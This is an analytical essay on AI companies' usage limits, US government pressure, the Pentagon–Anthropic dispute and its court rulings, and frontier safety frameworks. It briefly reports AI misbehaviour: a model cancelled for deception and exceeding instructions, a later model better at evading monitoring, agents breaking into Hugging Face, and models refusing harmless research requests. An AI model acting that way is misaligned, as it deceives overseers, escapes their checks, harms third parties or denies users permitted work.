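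Children were less well protected than the written rules suggest. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which the company released on 16 November 2026. But a ban on sexual material about children does not stop a chatbot from flirting with a child. Meta permitted such flirting in writing before Grok had companions, and Common Sense Media's results for ChatGPT for Teens suggest that age checks are still a weak safeguard.

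Limits on fiction for adults varied most, and companies' reasons for keeping them had little to do with third parties. OpenAI left ChatGPT's restrictions in place because adult mode looked risky and unprofitable. SpaceXAI restricted pornography for everyone with a British internet address, including adults, to keep it from children.

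## Pressure from the US government as critic and as customer

While British and European regulators were pressing xAI to tighten Grok, officials in Washington mostly wanted AI companies to loosen their models. Some accused chatbots of left-wing bias. Others were buying AI for the government and did not want models with the vendor's own limits.

### Accusations of "woke" bias

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Musk wrote that training AI to be "woke" was deadly because it meant training it to lie. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025, complained that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to be woke. Their best example was Google's Gemini, which generated images of racially mixed Nazi soldiers. Musk stood to gain from this criticism, since he sold a competing chatbot and spent the first months of 2025 advising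 the president.

The official inquiries that year required little of anyone. In February the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, invited public comments on "censorship" by technology platforms, but nobody had to reply. In March Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic but not xAI, to ask whether the Biden administration had pushed them to restrict lawful speech in AI products. His requests were voluntary, although the committee could have followed them with subpoenas.

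In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots asked to rank five recent presidents on antisemitism placed Trump last. He suggested that this might deceive consumers. That September the FTC acted on the opposite concern, that chatbots might be too permissive, and ordered seven companies, including xAI, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots.

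### The executive order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It binds the heads of federal agencies, and it affects AI companies only when they sell to those agencies. An agency may buy a large language model only if the developer follows two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model should be accurate and should acknowledge uncertainty.
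- Ideological neutrality: the developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump gave "diversity, equity and inclusion" as his main example of an ideology to keep out.

If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its neutrality terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model. A vendor can show neutrality by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, without having to hand over its weights. Trump also said that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

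The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Each vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user instructions and a way to report answers that break the principles. The office did not set a government-wide test that models must pass.

Neither the order nor the guidance requires a model to answer any particular request. A company that refuses some requests under published rules arguably satisfies both, because buyers can see the rules. The order could still indirectly affect the chatbots the public uses, because training one model for all customers costs less than training a separate one for the government.

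### Whether the chatbots' politics changed

The companies began publishing tests of their models' political neutrality soon after the order. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 questions on 100 political topics and said that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. In November Anthropic published a test that gives a model two matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

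OpenAI and Anthropic each graded their own models, and Anthropic used Claude as the judge. OpenAI's comparison is some evidence that its chatbot's politics changed, but it doesn't show why. The company had already endorsed "intellectual freedom" in its Model Spec of February 2025, five months before the order. Llama 4 scored low, although Meta had advertised it that April as politically balanced. Publishing a neutrality score is much easier than changing a model, so the new scores in late 2025 are better evidence of political pressure on companies than of a change in their models' politics.

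### Military-use policies, 2024 to 2025

Companies also loosened their rules on military work before the government threatened any of them. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, saying that some national security work fitted its mission and citing cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

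In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence and intelligence agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use its Llama models despite the licence's ban on military use. Three days earlier Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama. Meta could not take the weights back, so its ban restrained only users who obeyed the licence, including the American government. Meta therefore had a reasonable argument for the exception, as well as commercial and political reasons to make it.

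In February 2025 Google dropped the most explicit promise, its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It had made the pledge after staff protested against a project that used its software to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They meant competition between countries rather than companies, but OpenAI and Meta had also made their changes by then.

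American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a policy with fewer restrictions than the company's commercial policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of what happened next is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were discussing putting Claude on the department's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

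Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person, and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for the first. On the second, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life.

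Both restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it off once the department had it.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same passage he told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning", treating vendors' limits on warfare and chatbots' alleged political bias as parts of one problem.

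The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If so, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a supplier could restrict how the government used its technology.

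When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

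### What xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted

xAI was the quickest to agree. Axios reported on 23 February that it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and xAI announced no exceptions of its own.

Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that he shared Anthropic's red lines, yet OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also named three things its models would not do: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said that it would enforce these lines in several ways:

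- It would provide the models only through the cloud, and so not inside a drone or missile.
- It would keep control of its own safety filters.
- Its own security-cleared staff would stay involved.
- The contract would refer to surveillance law and weapons policy as they stood when the parties signed, so that a later change would not loosen the terms.

The published wording on weapons was narrower than OpenAI's summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the contract within days to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

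Amodei was scathing about these safeguards in an internal memo that leaked to the press, calling the filters "safety theater". That is too harsh on the cloud restriction, which would make at least one kind of autonomous weapon harder to build, but it is a fair criticism of contract language that mostly repeats existing law.

Google later signed a classified agreement that allowed "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported in April 2026. According to the report, the contract stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also denied Google any right to veto lawful operations and required the company to help adjust its safety filters on request. If the report is accurate, Google's contract included only a statement of intent on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Anthropic had insisted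 on a prohibition.

### The measures against Anthropic

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the department's terms. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, some agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off Claude.

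The formal designation of early March was narrower than Hegseth's post. It rested on two laws that each let the department exclude a supplier from certain contracts, and it did not bar defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. The day after the department finalised the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, e-mailed Amodei about the contract talks, writing "I think we are very close here."

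Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts. It estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, noted that these are the company's own figures and that no court has assessed damages.

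Meanwhile the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its cybersecurity model Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

### Two courts and two laws

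Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation challenged there. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

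Both courts later reached final rulings, and they disagreed.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct is a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
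| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department also dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin granted that the department could choose another vendor, but held that it could not penalize the company for its views.

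In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas turned to the text of FASCSA, which covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product, insert unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that training changes how the product functions, and that the law is concerned with what a supplier does rather than why. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but he called the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

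The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and the department had disagreed over whether Anthropic's terms permitted an overseas operation. Anthropic pointed the court to news reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The department feared that a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths, and the court found that fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

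Lin read both incidents differently. The researchers had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. Before the department acted, Amodei had also confirmed to it that he did not object to the operation. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. They were enough for the court in Washington because it asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour.

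Katsas's reading is also very broad. Every large provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them "manipulate" their products in his sense. OpenAI says the Pentagon let it keep control of its safety filters on the same weekend that the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

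The exclusion under FASCSA remains in force, and the California injunction still blocks the wider measures. A contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

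Michael was still criticizing Anthropic on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. This does not match the court record. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reported that Anthropic had allowed weapons development, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's Pentagon policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

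### Whether federal rules now bar refusals

The federal measures treat limits in a vendor's contract differently from refusals that it trains into the model.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Contractual limits | Refusals by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and guidance, 2025 | Agencies buying language models | Allowed | Allowed, if not covertly partisan |
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Pentagon purchasing staff | Barred by "any lawful use" language | Not named |
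| Draft clause, March 2026 | Vendors on government-wide contracts | Barred | Barred if based on the vendor's own policies |
| FASCSA, as the D.C. Circuit reads it | Suppliers that a department excludes | Can help to justify exclusion | Can justify exclusion |

The third row lists the most direct ban. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed it in the week after the Anthropic designation. The draft clause would have barred models from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Industry groups objected, and the agency left the clause out of the contract update it was written for.

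The executive order does not bar a vendor's refusals, and the clause that would have done so began as a draft. The Pentagon is much stricter. A company that keeps its own limits may lose the contract, and after September 2026 the department can also exclude it from other contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law in the same way against other American vendors.

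### What a refusal costs and what it changes

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to refuse a use it considers dangerous. It will refuse if:

q × H + R > C + P

H is the value the provider places on preventing the use, and q is the chance that its refusal will prevent it. R is what the provider gains from refusing whether or not the use is prevented, such as the loyalty of its staff and customers. C is the value of the contract, and P is any further punishment.

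The weak term is q, because the refusal prevents the use only if every capable rival also refuses. If there are three rivals and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Even if each has a 90% chance, q is only 73%. If one capable rival signs, q falls close to zero, and xAI had reportedly signed by the deadline. Open-weight models reduce q further.

Government pressure affects the other side of the formula. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. If we accept its estimate of several billion dollars in lost revenue for 2026 alone, P was at least ten times C. A company can weigh the loss of one customer against its principles as an ordinary business risk, but a penalty that reaches its other customers is much harder to accept, and other vendors could see what had happened. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit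 Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this argument in its rehearing request, saying the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The formula is too pessimistic in some respects. It treats a use as either prevented or not, but a refusal can also delay the use, or lower its quality if the refuser has the best model. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. A refusal can also change what rivals sign. OpenAI's amendment on surveillance came during a public argument that Anthropic's refusal had started, as some consumers were switching to Claude. R may also have been large. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, so investors were not scared off, though the injunction had protected the company from the worst of the measures.

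Joint action would raise q more than anything else. If the four companies with Pentagon agreements had all insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to negotiate or use weaker models. But competitors who agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law, and xAI showed no interest in such limits. Some employees were more willing to act jointly than their employers were, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

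### The government's argument

Hegseth and Trump based the government's case on who should decide. They argued that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and the courts enforce them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might have built in restrictions that the military did not know about.

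Some evidence supports the worry about a veto. Michael stated under oath that, in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. A commander can hardly plan an operation that depends on such a call. The point about hidden restrictions is weaker, because the department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly.

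The principle is also sound, though limited. If a supplier could limit the military on grounds of conscience, it could also do so for political or business reasons. Most people who approve of Anthropic's limits would not want Musk to decide which wars Grok may support. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

But the argument justifies choosing another vendor, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with, not telling contractors to stop dealing with the company in their civilian business. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives elected lawmakers less control than it seems to, because the Pentagon's main limits on autonomous weapons are in a department directive, which the secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. If Congress put the same limits into a statute, neither a secretary nor a supplier could waive them.

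## Dangerous capabilities: clauses about competitors and tighter access

The Pentagon dispute was about what one customer could do with Claude. Companies also set limits for all their customers on the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into well-defended computer systems. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, and some have added passages about what they will do if a rival is less careful.

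### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is a voluntary document in which a company names the abilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises safeguards for any model that has them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

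The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it does not cover harms such as a deepfake of a private person.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development.

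OpenAI's staff test each new model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote in that decision.

OpenAI can also narrow the framework by changing the framework's definitions. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to be covered by its Model Spec and usage policies.

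### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

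Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and three companies scored 8, 7 and 2. Under OpenAI's clause, the company at 8 could drop to any score above 2, and so could the company at 7 if it had the same clause. The clause would keep both from falling below the weakest company, but would let them settle just above it.

The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI well before that point, though OpenAI assesses that risk itself. It has far more users than most rivals, so loosening its model could add a lot of risk even if something similar were available elsewhere.

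Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly. It may never have approved weaker safeguards because a rival's were lax, but outsiders could hardly tell if it had.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0

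Anthropic made a stricter promise in the first version of its policy, from September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. Semafor called this a "binary trigger".

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

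An appendix on competitors lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay a model. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
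- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

The appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay, and it can release the model partly on the argument that others already pose the same risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve its risk assessments. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints directors, must also approve.

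Anthropic must explain such a decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, sometimes with redactions. It has to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

Uncertainty about rivals therefore leaves OpenAI's commitment in place but leaves Anthropic with no commitment to delay. OpenAI keeps its commitment unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic commits to delay only if it can show that it leads or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

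Anthropic kept one minimum protection that does not depend on competitors. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to "maintain or improve" its existing filters, access controls and security. Version 3.0's commitments on future dangers are looser.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included a broader passage in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if everyone used them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it attached no conditions to this passage.

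Meta's framework, from the same month, had a similar effect because it rated a model's danger by how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matches what a rival has already released arguably enables nothing unique. OpenAI avoids this problem at the threshold stage by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
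|---|---|---|---|
| What matters about rivals | One has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Whether they are far behind, or all careful | Whether they adopt similar protocols |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's | Anthropic must delay in those cases, and otherwise need not | Google may not adopt its own protocols |
| Who decides | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and scaling officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk is important | Not specified in the passage |
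| Public announcement | Required | Required in a Risk Report, with possible redactions | Not required by the passage |

### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

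Critics objected that the earlier policy had read as an unconditional promise. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that in 2023. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought new obligations under the old policy. The timing does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid them, but it adds to the suspicion, because the promise was closer to constraining the company than it had been in 2023.

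In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That is a weaker assurance, since any company is free to pause. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the appendix on competitors.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause also drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The criticism centred on a sentence in OpenAI's announcement saying it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system. On its own, that sentence makes the clause sound looser than it is, because OpenAI listed its conditions in the next sentence.

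A deeper objection to all reasoning about marginal risk is that it can leave every company without safeguards. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe if at least one of them lacks safeguards. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, each of the others can truthfully claim that dropping its own would add no risk. If they do, all three end up without safeguards, and none can reduce the 10% alone. Anthropic has promised to report absolute risk, which makes this problem visible to the public but does not stop it.

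### Restricted cyber access

In 2026 both companies tightened access, though they could plausibly have cited their rivals as a reason not to. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

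OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company in this situation to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run also remained on hold, and many of Astra's other workloads stayed paused until they met new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

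OpenAI slowed down, but it went from suspecting that it had a Critical model to selling one in less than four weeks. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026 it was still promising the update.

OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic similarly released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, the general version, has filters on dangerous subjects, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for a narrower set of customers.

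Anthropic had planned this kind of tiered access since October 2024. Under that plan, it would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work to compensate for weaker filters. Tiered access lets a company be permissive with a hospital's security team and strict with strangers. But the company decides who counts as trustworthy, and a small laboratory or an independent researcher may find it harder than a bank to prove that they qualify.

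OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and reported that the restrictions caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that cared only about keeping up with looser rivals would not have accepted this. But OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, since few customers want a model that attacks other companies.

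The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which runs these checks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the calls to slow down together

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The cancellation differs from a limit on user requests because the danger came from the model's own behaviour.

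Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. The next release supports his worry. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it called its "strongest safeguards yet", but its own tests showed that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring, as Mowshowitz noted with alarm in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

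Both companies want rivals to accept similar burdens. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Altman agreed with the aim. In a second essay, Amodei set out what he considers the minimum for effective legislation and described how competition can also raise standards. He asks people who turn down other companies' job offers because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to tell those companies why, and he claims that the companies then take more interest in the practice.

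In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build the most capable models itself.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Two days later Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarised the report, stressed that neither company had committed to a general halt.

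Critics see a commercial interest in these calls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes the companies' safety concerns are mostly sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals, many of them Chinese, just as they seek money from the public. Rules that slowed those rivals would help OpenAI and Anthropic whatever their motives. The conflict of interest does not make the danger less real, though, and a company that wanted only to protect its sales would have little reason to shelve its own product.

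### Researchers whose work is blocked

Defending computer systems takes many of the same skills as attacking them, and vaccine researchers study the same pathogens as weapon makers, so the filters are likely to block some legitimate work in both fields. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of Weidener and colleagues' harmless protein-design requests. Anthropic has twice loosened its newer filters, the first time after customer feedback.

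There is much less evidence that researchers have moved to less restricted models. Graphistry, a security company, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This recommendation doesn't show that anyone switched, or that refusals were the reason.

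Price could explain a switch just as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the tasks that both models always solved. A security team can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, without sending a client's data to an outside company. To separate these motives, someone would have to ask the teams, or compare how many left before and after a provider tightened its filters.

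### The open-weight lag

If one company restricts a capability, people who want it can wait until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. AISI measured how long that takes by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counting the months between their releases.

AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released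 between January and September 2025.

Other estimates support the lower end. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and Mozilla put the general gap between closed American models and open-weight ones at just over four months.

One provider's restriction limits access to a capability for roughly

D = min(r, L)

where r is the number of months until another closed provider offers the same capability without the restriction, and L is the open-weight lag. If every closed provider restricts it, D equals L. The table applies AISI's figures, including the longest lag it measured in 2025, to three closed models.

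| Model | Released | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

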